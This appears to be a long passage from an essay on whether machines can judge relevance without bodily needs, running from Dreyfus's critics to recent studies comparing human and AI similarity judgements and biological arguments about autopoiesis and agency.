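Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, took the opposite view in 1968. He wrote that hunger, thirst, the sexual drive and the avoidance of pain are in the human brain because they keep us alive. He called them "parochial" because one can imagine complex information-processing systems that behave intelligently without them.

Dreyfus replied that our bodily needs, directly or indirectly, give us our sense of the task at hand, and that this sense makes some of our experience significant and the rest insignificant. Sutherland could accept this account of people and still think that something else might give a different system its sense of the task. Imagining such a system doesn't show that anyone could build one, but Dreyfus's reply answers Sutherland only if needs are the only possible source of that sense.

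In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser had made a complaint closer to Dreyfus's. He named three features of human thinking that he could not find in any existing or planned program. Human thinking is part of a process of growth and development. It begins in close association with emotions and never entirely loses that association. Almost everything people do serves several motives at once.

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) quoted Neisser's list and accepted that the programs of the time differed from people in all these ways. He then tried to account for emotion and multiple motives, and left growth to another paper. His theory was about human psychology, but he built it from mechanisms that some programs already had in simple form.

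Simon assumed that people can attend to only a few things at a time, so that one goal usually controls what they do. They drop that goal when they achieve it, get close enough, or run out of time or things to try. Other needs wait in a queue, and hunger can add "find food" to it well before the person is in danger of starving. A single goal can also involve many criteria. A gentleman who wants dinner also wants to wear a dinner jacket, use a knife and fork, and eat cooked beef that he obtained legally. Simon saw no need, at least in the short run, to call hunger the real goal and treat the other criteria as extras.

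A queue responds too slowly to sudden danger, such as a thrown stone, so Simon added an interrupt. A noticing process runs almost continuously alongside the main task. When it detects an urgent need, it sets the task aside and starts another. The trigger might be a sudden noise, a pressing bodily need or a memory that arouses anxiety. Simon thought this mechanism accounts for much of what we call emotional behaviour, and that the behaviour fades with practice because interruptions become less frequent. Someone learning to ride a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with practice can talk and balance at the same time.

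Dreyfus objected that in programs of this kind, "emotions" interrupt work on one problem to bring in outside factors or switch to another problem, whereas in people, emotions and concerns accompany thinking and guide it. This isn't quite fair to Simon, who also says that motivation controls attention and so determines which aspects of the environment are relevant to an organism. In Simon's theory, some goal always guides the system, and the interrupt changes which goal it is.

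Simon's theory is more vulnerable on the noticing process, which has to distinguish what is urgent from what isn't. He mostly relies on events being intense and unexpected, and a line in an obituary column isn't intense. He does allow for interruptions by associations in memory, and one of these could make the gambler stop and think. But he doesn't explain how the right association comes to mind out of all the possible ones, which was Taylor's question. Simon's example of the gentleman raises a similar difficulty. The theory treats the culture's requirements for a proper dinner as a finished set of criteria and doesn't explain how a vague discomfort turned into a wish for that sort of dinner.

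### Papert's attack

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a furious memo called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). It replied to earlier papers by Dreyfus that already used the horse race example and the regress argument. Papert mentions his pleasure at having arranged a chess game in which an MIT program beat Dreyfus.

In much of the memo, Papert accused Dreyfus of comparing computers with idealized people. Dreyfus had objected that a machine that leaves out some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human with the same information. Papert pointed out that the same is true of any human who isn't "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective". He also thought talk of an "infinity of facts" was too vague to support any conclusion about brains or computers.

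He was right about the infinity, but a few million facts would be enough to cause the relevance problem. The problem also remains even though people sometimes miss relevant facts. A gambler who overlooks the obituary has made an ordinary mistake, but we still have to explain how another gambler, who reads it over breakfast, sees what it means for the race.

Papert called another of Dreyfus's errors the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to declare a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out. As an example, he said that Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by going through the list one item at a time. He made a similar charge about context. Dreyfus had argued that each word in a sentence helps to fix the context and the context helps to fix each word, so a program would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert compared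 this to saying that nobody can solve these equations, because one has to know *y* to find *x* and *x* to find *y*:

- *x* + *y* = 101
- *x* − *y* = 99

Adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. A program can likewise work out several things at once, even though each depends on the others.

This is a good answer to the claim that the circle is hopeless. It does less to solve the relevance problem, because whoever wrote the equations had already decided that *x* and *y* mattered. In the horse race, the difficulty is knowing which equations to write. Papert said that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem, but he denied that Dreyfus had shed any light on it.

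### Which machines does the argument rule out?

The claim that any fact may matter applies to people as much as to machines. The regress is a problem only for a system that selects facts by explicit rules and needs another rule each time to apply the last one. Even an ordinary computer doesn't need rules without end, because at the lowest level its circuits respond to their inputs without a further rule. Dreyfus accepts this but objects that the programmer has to end the regress with data that mean the same thing in every situation, whereas people end it wherever the practical situation allows. A machine that responded to new situations on the basis of past ones, without written rules for recognising them, might escape the regress.

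Dreyfus argued that no digital computer can have a need that is not yet definite, because a digital computer is always in some definite state. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. A machine's memory can be in a definite state without determining what the machine will turn out to need. Papert had similarly pointed out that the letter *x* in a program is a definite symbol even when nobody has decided which number it stands for.

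Dreyfus's own notes also count against this step. He accepts that a computer could indirectly simulate human behaviour by solving the equations that describe the physical processes in the brain. If so, a machine with only definite states could in principle behave like a person discovering a need. Dreyfus could reply that the machine wouldn't really have the need, but that would be a different claim, because the book is about whether computers can produce intelligent behaviour.

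The philosopher Bernard Williams argued along these lines in his 1973 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. Dreyfus had allowed that people might one day construct an artificial organism. Williams replied that if they understood it well enough to construct it, they would understand how its structure produced its behaviour, and it's unclear why they couldn't then model that structure on a digital machine. This might be hopelessly difficult in practice, and Williams agreed that simple human tasks might need systems nobody had yet imagined. But Dreyfus claimed to have proved more than practical difficulty.

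### Does concern explain relevance?

Williams had another objection, which applies whatever the machine is made of. Dreyfus listed the ability to tell the essential from the inessential among the special powers people bring to a problem. Williams argued that solving a complex problem largely consists in making this distinction, so saying that machines can't make it amounts to saying that they can't solve such problems, without explaining why.

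The claim that our concerns select the relevant facts may be open to the same objection. Two gamblers could be equally eager to win and both read that Smith's mother has died, yet only one might think of the race. Their concern is the same, so it can't explain the difference. Taylor's example suggests that knowledge does, since his gambler already knew that Smith was easily upset. Wanting to win gives a gambler a reason to ask what could go wrong, but the gambler also needs a general understanding of how people and horses behave. Neither Taylor nor Dreyfus explains how that understanding produces the right thought at the right moment.

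Dreyfus might not have minded this much. He says in the book that his description of human experience can't be an alternative scientific theory, because he thinks the demand for a theory made of precise rules is part of the mistake (though by 2007 he was looking to brain science for an explanation). Williams didn't accept this. He wrote that the facts about human life that stop the regress no doubt exist, but there is no reason to expect them to be inexplicable. And if someone can explain them, it's unclear why nobody could build them, or a good enough weaker version, into a machine.

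The description was still a useful warning to the AI researchers of 1972, though it doesn't mention the body or its needs. If Taylor and Dreyfus are right, people don't first take in neutral facts and then search them for useful ones, so a program that stores and searches millions of neutral facts is a poor model of what people do.

Concerns are less closely tied to needs than Dreyfus suggests. People bet on horses for money, for fun or to impress their friends. A bookmaker's clerk may set the odds for a wage without caring who wins, and would probably notice the obituary too. The wage can be traced back to food and shelter, but hunger doesn't explain how the clerk knows that grief affects jockeys. If needs are necessary here, the most likely reason is that nobody could have learned to understand such things without having had needs at some time.

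Dreyfus said little about whether a machine could become intelligent by learning. He said he was criticizing the attempt to program a fully formed adult intelligence, which he compared with Athena springing from the head of Zeus. He wrote that the psychology and computers of the time could not settle whether a computer could start with a baby's fixed responses and gradually learn. He suspected that learning uses the same abilities as mature intelligence, and he thought the answer would depend on how large a part indefinite needs play in learning.

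## Can a learning machine generalise as we do without our needs?

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write down what makes an output right. This avoids the regress in which rules need further rules for applying them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted in 1988 that neural networks, unlike symbolic AI, don't require every domain to have a theory.

The brothers had a separate reason to doubt that a network could have common sense. A network has to generalise, which means giving suitable outputs for inputs it wasn't trained on. After training on many pictures of chairs, it should apply the label "chair" to new things of the same type. "What counts as the same type?" they asked. Suppose the network labels a tree stump as a chair. Its designer might call this a failure to generalise, but one could equally say that the network had been using a different definition all along, perhaps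 "thing to sit on", and that nobody noticed until it was shown a stump. Intelligence tests that ask people to continue a sequence have the same ambiguity. Several answers are possible, but most people share a sense of which one is simple and reasonable, a sense that Wittgenstein's pupil lacked when he wrote 1004 after 1000.

The article cites a small network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships, which people describe by features such as generation and nationality. Some of the network's units came to respond roughly to those features, but most responded to nothing anyone could name. From some random starting points, the network learned its associations without obviously using the everyday features.

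Designers dealt with the ambiguity by limiting a network in advance to a family of acceptable generalisations, called the hypothesis space. With enough examples, only one member of the family still fits. The brothers thought this was fine for toy problems but not for real situations, where much of intelligence consists in generalising in a way that suits the context. Such a network has only the intelligence its designer built in for one context.

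To generalise as we do, a network that learned from its own experience would have to find the same outputs appropriate, so the brothers thought it must share our needs and our vulnerable kind of body. They made an important exception for a network that a trainer teaches to make associations the trainer has specified.

### The swan, the duckling and the canoe

The argument's formal core is Watanabe's theorem, which Dreyfus had already discussed in his 1972 book. It's called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

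Take four objects: a swan, a duckling, a canoe and a kettle. Any selection of them counts as a class, including all of them and none of them. Each object is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes. The swan and the duckling are both in exactly four:

- swan, duckling
- swan, duckling, canoe
- swan, duckling, kettle
- all four objects

The swan and the canoe also share four classes: the two alone, the two with the duckling, the two with the kettle, and all four objects. The same holds for every pair, because each of the other two objects can be in or out of the class. With *n* objects there are 2ⁿ classes, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. If similarity is the number of shared classes, all pairs are equally similar.

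Giving the classes different weights breaks the tie. If "birds" has a weight of 5 and every other class has a weight of 1, the swan and the duckling score 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the swan and the canoe still score 4. But the arithmetic works just as well with other weights. Someone steering a rowing boat might give the 5 to "large things on the water" instead, which would make the swan more like the canoe.

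Counting only simple properties, such as colour and shape, doesn't settle which things are alike, because which properties are simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. If we describe things by colour and shape, a black circle has something in common with a black square and nothing in common with a white square. But suppose we call a thing "matched" if it is a black circle or a white square, and describe everything by its shape and whether it is matched. This loses no information, since the black things are the matched circles and the unmatched squares. Now the black circle has a property in common with the white square and none with the black square. "Matched" seems artificial to us, but logic alone gives no reason to prefer "black".

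### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

Unlike Watanabe's theorem, which is about similarity, the no-free-lunch theorems that several computer scientists proved in the 1990s are about prediction. Suppose a learner finds out whether the swan, the duckling and the canoe have some hidden property, and has to guess whether the kettle has it. Whatever the first three answers were, one possible pattern continues with "yes" and another with "no". If all patterns are equally likely, any guess is right half the time, however many examples the learner has seen. Averaged over every possible pattern, no method of learning predicts unseen cases better than random guessing, and a method that does well on some patterns does correspondingly badly on others.

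Learning works in practice because some patterns are much more common than others. For example, things with feathers tend to share many other traits. A learner needs a bias, a preference for some patterns before it has seen the evidence, and it does well if the bias fits the world it is in.

This supports the brothers' view that examples alone can't determine how a network generalises. But to predict well, a network needs a bias that fits the world, not necessarily one that fits our needs. People who hunted whales had practical reasons to group them with fish, but a biologist who groups them with cows makes better predictions about their lungs and milk.

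### Does the weighting have to come from needs?

The argument that a network needs a weighting, and therefore must have our needs, works only if nothing else could give it a weighting close enough to ours. Our needs are a plausible source of our own weighting, since animals that failed to tell tigers from harmless creatures would have left fewer descendants. But another learner might acquire a similar weighting without that evolutionary history.

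A learning machine might learn which similarities matter to us, because people's writing reflects this. People write about birds, and about things that float, but hardly ever about swans, canoes and kettles as a kind. A network that predicts text well has to pick up such regularities. It could also learn from people's direct judgements of what is similar to what.

Learning a weighting also requires generalising from examples, so the network needs a bias for that too. This second bias might be much less specific than an organism's needs, however. Whether the ordinary biases of neural networks are enough is an empirical question.

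The brothers might also say that such a network has merely learned what its trainer specified. In 1988, that meant one designer's definitions for one task. Nobody specifies the groupings in a large body of text, which come from millions of people writing for many purposes. Whether learning these groupings amounts to acquiring a culture is a further question. The objection about context still applies if the weighting works only in cases close to the examples.

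### Which is the odd one out?

Psychologists measure people's weightings by showing someone three objects and asking which is least like the other two. Each object provides context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected about 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, using 1,854 objects. People disagree often enough that even an ideal predictor of individual choices would be right only about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for guessing.

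Du, Fu and colleagues put the same 4.7 million questions to two models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). GPT-3.5 received only the names and short descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The researchers then looked for the properties behind the choices by scoring every object on 66 dimensions, so that two objects with high scores on the same dimensions tend to stay together. People can usually tell what a dimension is about, such as animals or food, by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

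Of the 66 dimensions, 38 had at least a loose counterpart in the people and in both models. By a stricter standard, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly with human ones. GPT-3.5 had no body, and no pictures either, so this is a substantial overlap. (The paper also reports that Gemini reached 85.9% of the best possible accuracy, but this measures how well the dimensions predict Gemini's own choices, not people's.)

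The mismatches were systematic. People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, and for tubular and curved things. The models mostly lacked these and had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. A missing dimension can change which object is chosen as the odd one out. Suppose a tomato scores 1 on both "food" and "red", milk scores 1 on "food" only, and a fire engine scores 1 on "red" only. The tomato is then equally similar to the other two, and people may disagree about which of those is the odd one out. Without "red", the tomato is similar only to the milk, so the fire engine is the odd one out. GPT-3.5 may have lacked colour dimensions partly because the descriptions rarely mentioned colour, but Gemini had the pictures and still lacked dimensions for particular colours.

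*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and a network trained only to classify photographs performed an odd-one-out task. People relied mainly on what things are, while the network relied more on how they look. So a network can learn to give some features more weight than others without having needs, but which features get more weight seems to depend on what it learned from.

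The match also depends on later training. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models about the similarity of 128 objects. Models with extra training in following instructions matched people better, while model size and training on images made little difference. This fits the idea of a borrowed weighting, since instruction training adds examples of how people want questions answered but no body or needs. The finding about size may not hold generally. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five language models with 20 people on ratings of 766 words, and the larger models came closer to the people.

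E, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*. They measured how often three versions of the open model Qwen3-VL made the same choice as a person on 453,642 questions held back from training. They then trained the models on other human choices, along with written reasons based on the dimension that seemed to matter most to people.

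| Size of model | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After training on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion connections | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The best of these results is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to the ceiling of 68.7%. The models are fairly small, so their scores may be a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026. Naming the decisive dimension in the prompt lowered the smallest model's score from 53.4% to 49.0%, while training on choices raised it. This is consistent with Dreyfus's argument that telling a machine what matters only gives it another fact to deal with. But he took this as a reason to think that the machine must have needs, and here more examples were enough to improve the score.

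Shani and Soffer (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, offer an interpretation closer to the brothers' view. They compared more than 40 language models with the results of classic experiments on human categories. The models mostly agreed with people about the boundaries between categories but missed finer distinctions within them. Shani and Soffer suggest that the models compress information efficiently, whereas people keep details that help them adapt to different situations. Keeping those details would make sense for creatures with changing needs, though the comparison doesn't show that needs are the cause.

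### Can a borrowed weighting travel?

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gave an early sign that a weighting learned from human judgements can generalise beyond the objects people judged. Making image networks larger didn't reliably bring them closer to human judgements, but learning a simple reweighting of their features from some of the odd-one-out data did. The reweighting also improved the match with two other sets of human judgements.

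Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues took this much further in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They fitted a "teacher" network to the human choices, used it to label a huge number of new triplets of photographs, and trained other networks on those labels. Before this training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals.

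The researchers then collected new human judgements. On questions about broadly different kinds of things, the original networks agreed with people 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. Individual people agreed with the majority answer 62% of the time. On fine distinctions within a category, the retrained networks agreed less often than individual people did, at 59% to 63% against 66%. Two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better original networks and clearly worse than the retrained ones.

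The retrained networks also got better at tasks unrelated to judging similarity. When they learned a category from a single labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs that people find easy but networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. This is probably the best evidence here against the 1988 argument. The networks acquired part of our weighting from people's judgements, without having our needs, and it helped them generalise to pictures that nobody had judged.

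### What happens where the human examples run out?

A defender of the brothers can accept these results but point out that the tests use lizards, tomatoes and other things that people have described and sorted many times. Because people have needs, they can find out whether something entirely new matters to them, but a machine with a borrowed weighting may have no basis for judging it.

The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes and the lengths of lines. The results on shapes might be evidence that knowledge borrowed from people fails where there is none to borrow, since an unfamiliar shape has no name and no history of human use. But the poor results on line lengths suggest a problem with seeing rather than with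 knowing what matters.

New contexts are a harder test than new objects, because people's weightings change from one moment to the next. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a cart with a horse. A standard network picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two pictures show vehicles. When people saw the three next to a picture of a deer, they picked the canoe. Born and colleagues therefore let the context picture set the weights. In their model, the similarity of pictures *i* and *j* in context *c* is

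*s*(*i*, *j* | *c*) = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*꜀ *x*ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the lists of numbers by which the network represents the two pictures, and *A*꜀ is a table of weights that depends on the context. This raised accuracy by up to 15% over a version with fixed weights. So a network can learn from human choices how a weighting should shift, at least when the context is another picture.

Other contexts may be harder to learn. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), contextual information raised people's ratings of creativity but didn't significantly change those of six language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. People may have been wrong to let the context sway them, but the models clearly weren't generalising as people do.

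If the 1988 argument is right, the borrowed weighting should be worst where our needs and feelings are most involved. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* provides some support for this. Four language models' ratings correlated above 0.82 with people's ratings for how concrete a word is, but below 0.45 for arousal, which is roughly how strongly a word stirs people up. People may also agree less with one another about arousal, which would limit how well any model could match them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that language models have a similar weakness with the sensory and motor features of concepts.

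A better test would change what people want and check whether models can predict how their groupings change. A person might group a tomato with a sandwich when hungry, but with a ball when looking for something to throw. Born and colleagues list goals and motivational states among the influences that their model still leaves out. A model could learn a lot about hunger from what hungry people have written, so the interesting cases would be wants that hardly anyone has described.

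In some fields, though, the aim isn't to match people. E and colleagues caution that their 66 dimensions, which come from everyday objects, may not cover the abstractions needed in mathematics. Mathematicians learn which properties of a surface are important partly by seeing which ones lead to proofs, not from hunger or fear. A machine that can check its proofs could learn from the same results.

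## Does a thing have to be alive for anything to matter to it?

A program may become very good at finding proofs without caring whether it ever finds one. John Haugeland thought this lack of caring was the trouble with AI in general. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he complained that computers "don't give a damn", and he didn't think they could really read a story, though they might process one. To follow an ordinary story, a reader has to see why a character feels ashamed or relieved, and Haugeland thought only a being that cares who it is, over a whole life, can care about guilt, achievement or death.

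Neither Haugeland's complaint nor Heidegger's account of care explains why a being that cares who it is should also need food. Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's, had already suggested a connection in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts by staying the same lump of matter, but an organism has to keep replacing its matter. It takes in food, builds some of it into its body and gets rid of the waste, and it dies if it stops. Jonas thought that need began with this process, because it makes some things good or bad for the organism itself and not just for somebody watching it.

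Jonas sharply distinguished organisms from machines that steer themselves towards a target. A homing torpedo corrects its course much as a predator does, but in his view it serves the purpose of the people who fired it and has none of its own. The torpedo is a good example because it destroys itself when it hits its target.

### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described self-maintenance more exactly and called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". A system is autopoietic if it continually produces its own parts, including its boundary, and those parts keep the production going.

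The standard example is a single cell. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, breaks its self-production into three processes, each of which depends on the other two:

- Metabolism makes large molecules such as proteins and fats.
- These molecules fold or assemble into working parts, which they do properly only in the right chemical surroundings.
- The cell's membrane keeps the surroundings right by controlling what goes in and out, and it consists of fats and proteins that metabolism has made.

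A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts the wax it burns, but it doesn't make the wax or the wick. Jaeger, a biologist who now works mainly on philosophy, concludes that an organism's first goal is to keep producing itself, and that nobody had to give it this goal.

The step from self-production to goals is controversial even among people who accept the biology. Maturana and Varela originally described living systems as purposeless and thought purposes belong to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. *Living systems*, a comparison of the two schools that grew out of their work, raises the question of whether talk of purposes and values in living things is an anthropomorphic bias. Someone who says that a bacterium wants sugar has to explain how it differs from a river, which nobody thinks wants to reach the sea.

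### Why staying alive isn't enough

Suppose a cell dies when its store of energy falls below 10 units. If all we know about the cell is that it produces itself, a fall from 90 units to 11 makes no difference, because it still produces itself at 11. By that standard a cell is either alive or dead, and a living cell can't be doing badly.

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a requirement called adaptivity. An adaptive system can register that it is moving towards the limit of what it can survive and change what it is doing before it gets there. For an adaptive cell, the fall from 90 to 11 is a change for the worse that it can respond to. Adaptivity also distinguishes the bacterium from the river, which does nothing to keep itself flowing when the rain stops.

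The usual example of adaptivity is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. Many bacteria swim in a roughly straight line for a moment, tumble, and set off again in a random direction. They tumble less often when the sugar around them is getting more concentrated, so they swim further toward the sugar than away from it. Sugar is food, and more of it is better, only for a creature that can use it.

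Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) stress in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that the bacterium doesn't intend anything and has no idea what it is doing. They still count its behaviour as a basic way of telling good from bad, which evolved by trial and error over many generations.

But in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. At least in those cases, a sensor guides the bacterium from moment to moment, not a need. The need explains why evolution kept the sensor. The connection between need and behaviour is therefore fairly indirect, a bit like the one between a thermostat and the person in the room, except that the bacterium itself benefits.

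### Small worlds and large worlds

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) turned this account of goals into an argument against artificial general intelligence, which Jaeger and colleagues extended two years later. They rely on a distinction between small and large worlds that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, one can list everything that matters in advance. Chess is an example, because its rules fix the possible positions and moves. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and nobody can make such a list. For example, a café owner whose takings have fallen might have to consider the coffee, the roadworks outside or a rumour about mice.

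Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Organisms live in a large world.
2. Rules of inference work only on a well-defined problem, which has a fixed goal, a fixed set of possible actions and a fixed list of features to consider.
3. Before an organism can use such rules, it therefore has to turn its situation into a well-defined problem by picking out what is relevant.
4. No algorithm can do this in general. The things that are relevant in different situations have no property in common. An algorithm that searched for them would also need another search to decide where to look, and so on without end.
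5. What is relevant to a system depends on its goals, and only a system that produces itself and can perish has goals of its own. People supply an algorithm's goals.
6. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so they do something that no algorithm can fully capture.
7. General intelligence includes coping with ill-defined situations and setting one's own goals. No program on an ordinary computer can therefore have it, even if the computer controls a robot.

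Dreyfus described the same regress in 1972. But he was writing about human adults and traced relevance to their bodily needs and culture, whereas Jaeger and colleagues trace it to self-production, which they say every organism is capable of.

Roli and colleagues illustrate the argument with an engine block. It is meant for driving a car, but people can also use it as a paperweight, a tractor chassis or a wine rack, or crack coconuts on its corners. Nobody could list all its possible uses, or deduce from its use as a paperweight that it can also crack coconuts. These uses are affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what a creature's surroundings offer it, whether good or bad.

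Suppose a robot has to open coconuts using only an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. It might also find that it can push the block to the left. The robot would need some way to tell that the first discovery is useful and the second isn't, but opening the coconut may take several steps, and it gets no sign of progress until the last one. A designer could program in the fact that hard corners break brittle things, but Roli and colleagues say that the robot would then be making a deduction, not discovering a new use.

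Jaeger has another reason to think a robot body wouldn't help. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, and a robot's control program doesn't build the chips that run it. A cell has no such separation. Its genes code for the enzymes that read the genes, and the enzymes work only after they fold into shape, which depends on the state of the whole cell as well as the code.

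Cells and computers do work differently in this way, but that doesn't yet show that they differ in what they can do. So the argument still depends on its claims about relevance and goals.

### What does "fixed in advance" rule out?

Neural networks seem to be a counterexample, because nobody writes down the categories they learn. Roli and colleagues reply that designers still implicitly fix what a network can find by choosing its learning algorithm, the variables in its data and the score it has to improve. Jaeger adds that the correlations a language model picks up were already in the data, even if no human could have seen them.

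If the reply means only that the set of possible outputs is complete from the start, it's true but rules out very little. A keyboard with 50 keys can produce 50¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁶⁹⁹) different texts of 1,000 characters. That set is complete before anyone touches the keyboard, yet it includes descriptions of inventions nobody has thought of. The difficulty is finding the useful texts. If the reply means that a trained system can't find a useful text unless people have already found it, that would be a serious limit. But this limit doesn't follow from somebody having chosen the keys and the score, and testing is the way to find out whether it exists.

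The coconut example has a similar problem. A mechanic stranded with a coconut and an engine block also knows beforehand that hard corners break brittle things. If using this knowledge means that the robot hasn't discovered anything, the mechanic hasn't either. Roli and colleagues think the root of the difference is that the robot can't want anything. The mechanic's hunger does give the mechanic a reason to look for a tool, but the robot's instruction to open coconuts could do the same job. (A language model would very probably suggest the engine block if someone asked, though by now its training data may include their paper.)

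Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism's actions come partly from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objected that a language model has such a history in its weights, the connection strengths it acquired in training. The objection seems right about memory, since two networks with different training can respond differently to the same question. The weights don't produce and maintain themselves as a cell does, but no one has yet shown that a system must do this to solve problems well.

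Roli and colleagues' best evidence comes from artificial life, the attempt to make lifelike processes in computers. In a simulation called Avida, small programs reproduce and compete, and some have evolved into parasites. But such simulations tend to stop producing more complexity after a certain point. Roli and colleagues think this is because the programs can feed only on what the designers made edible at the start. They may well be right about Avida, but whether their explanation applies to a system that learns from pictures and writing about the actual world is less clear, because no designer decided what that world contains.

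It is also unclear how much a machine would lack by not being alive. Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove every truth about numbers. They draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithmic model can capture everything a living system might do. But Roli and colleagues accept that these unprovable truths are very rare in practice, and that one can always extend a model of an organism to cover behaviour it missed. If the behaviour that no model captures is just as rare, a machine could lack it and still deal with an enormous range of new problems.

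### Does it matter where a goal comes from?

Jaeger says that an algorithm either acts on behalf of an agent or doesn't act at all. On this view, a program's goals belong to the people who wrote it or use it. Jaeger and colleagues argue that real motivation comes from mortality, because a system that can't die or be damaged has no reason to do anything.

But the origin of a goal may make little difference to how well someone pursues it. The bookmaker's clerk, who sets the odds for a wage and doesn't care which horse wins, would probably notice the obituary too. The example shows that a person can take on someone else's goal and still see what is relevant to it. The clerk has needs, though, so it doesn't show that something without needs could do the job.

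Like machines, organisms didn't choose their most basic goals. A bacterium didn't decide to seek sugar. Natural selection shaped its responses, as Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge. They would reply that the goal is still the bacterium's own, because the bacterium keeps itself alive by pursuing it. That is a good reason to say that sugar matters to the bacterium, but a weaker reason to expect it to find sugar better than a machine with the same sensors and a goal that came from elsewhere, perhaps from training.

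Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Both papers by Jaeger and Roli use the AI researcher Herbert Roitblat's list of the features of general intelligence, which includes reasoning, learning, common sense and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". A machine might do the last of these in the service of a goal that people gave it, if the phrase means choosing intermediate goals and changing them when circumstances change. If it means having a goal that comes from producing oneself, then only organisms and things very like them can qualify, but that conclusion follows mostly from the definition.

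Roli and colleagues themselves raise a related worry that no experiment may be able to distinguish a sophisticated mimic from a true agent. They answer that their theory also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, so it explains more than a theory on which organisms merely process inputs. This supports the claim that organisms are agents, but it doesn't identify anything a good enough mimic would fail to do.

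Survival also explains only some of what matters to people. Jaeger treats most self-sacrifice as a way of helping relatives or others of the same species, and calls suicide a curious exception. *Generative models of living development* (Yin and Wu, 2026) gives the more ordinary example of a person who goes hungry to honour a promise. Yin and Wu hold that staying viable sets an organism's most basic standards, but that social and symbolic standards can conflict with its immediate biological advantage. The person may have to be alive for the promise to matter, but it matters because of the culture in which people make promises and hold one another to them.

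### What follows from the continuity of life and mind?

Many people who trace goals to self-maintenance also think that life and mind are continuous, meaning that mind is a more elaborate form of what every organism already does. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, call cognition and consciousness elaborations on the natural agency of simple organisms.

Even if they are right about this, it wouldn't follow that only living things can have minds. Continuity would explain how our kind of mind arose, and might mean that every organism has the beginnings of one. Ruling out machines would also require showing that nothing else could produce a mind, and a long record without exceptions isn't enough to show that. Macrine (2026) points out in *The Embodied Hijack* that throughout human evolution, every source of fluent and responsive conversation was a living body that could come to harm. Language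 models are the first exception. Macrine uses this to explain why people keep treating chatbots as though someone were there, but it also shows that a connection can hold throughout human history without being necessary.

In *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, Schlicht (2018) objects to treating cognition and biology as the same field. He wants a theory that separates cognitive science from other sciences and leaves open the possibility of artificial intelligence. He accepts that a simple creature can direct itself at something in its surroundings without mentally representing it. But he thinks a creature can be directed at things that don't exist, such as fictional characters, only if it has the right kind of architecture for representing them, which being alive doesn't guarantee.

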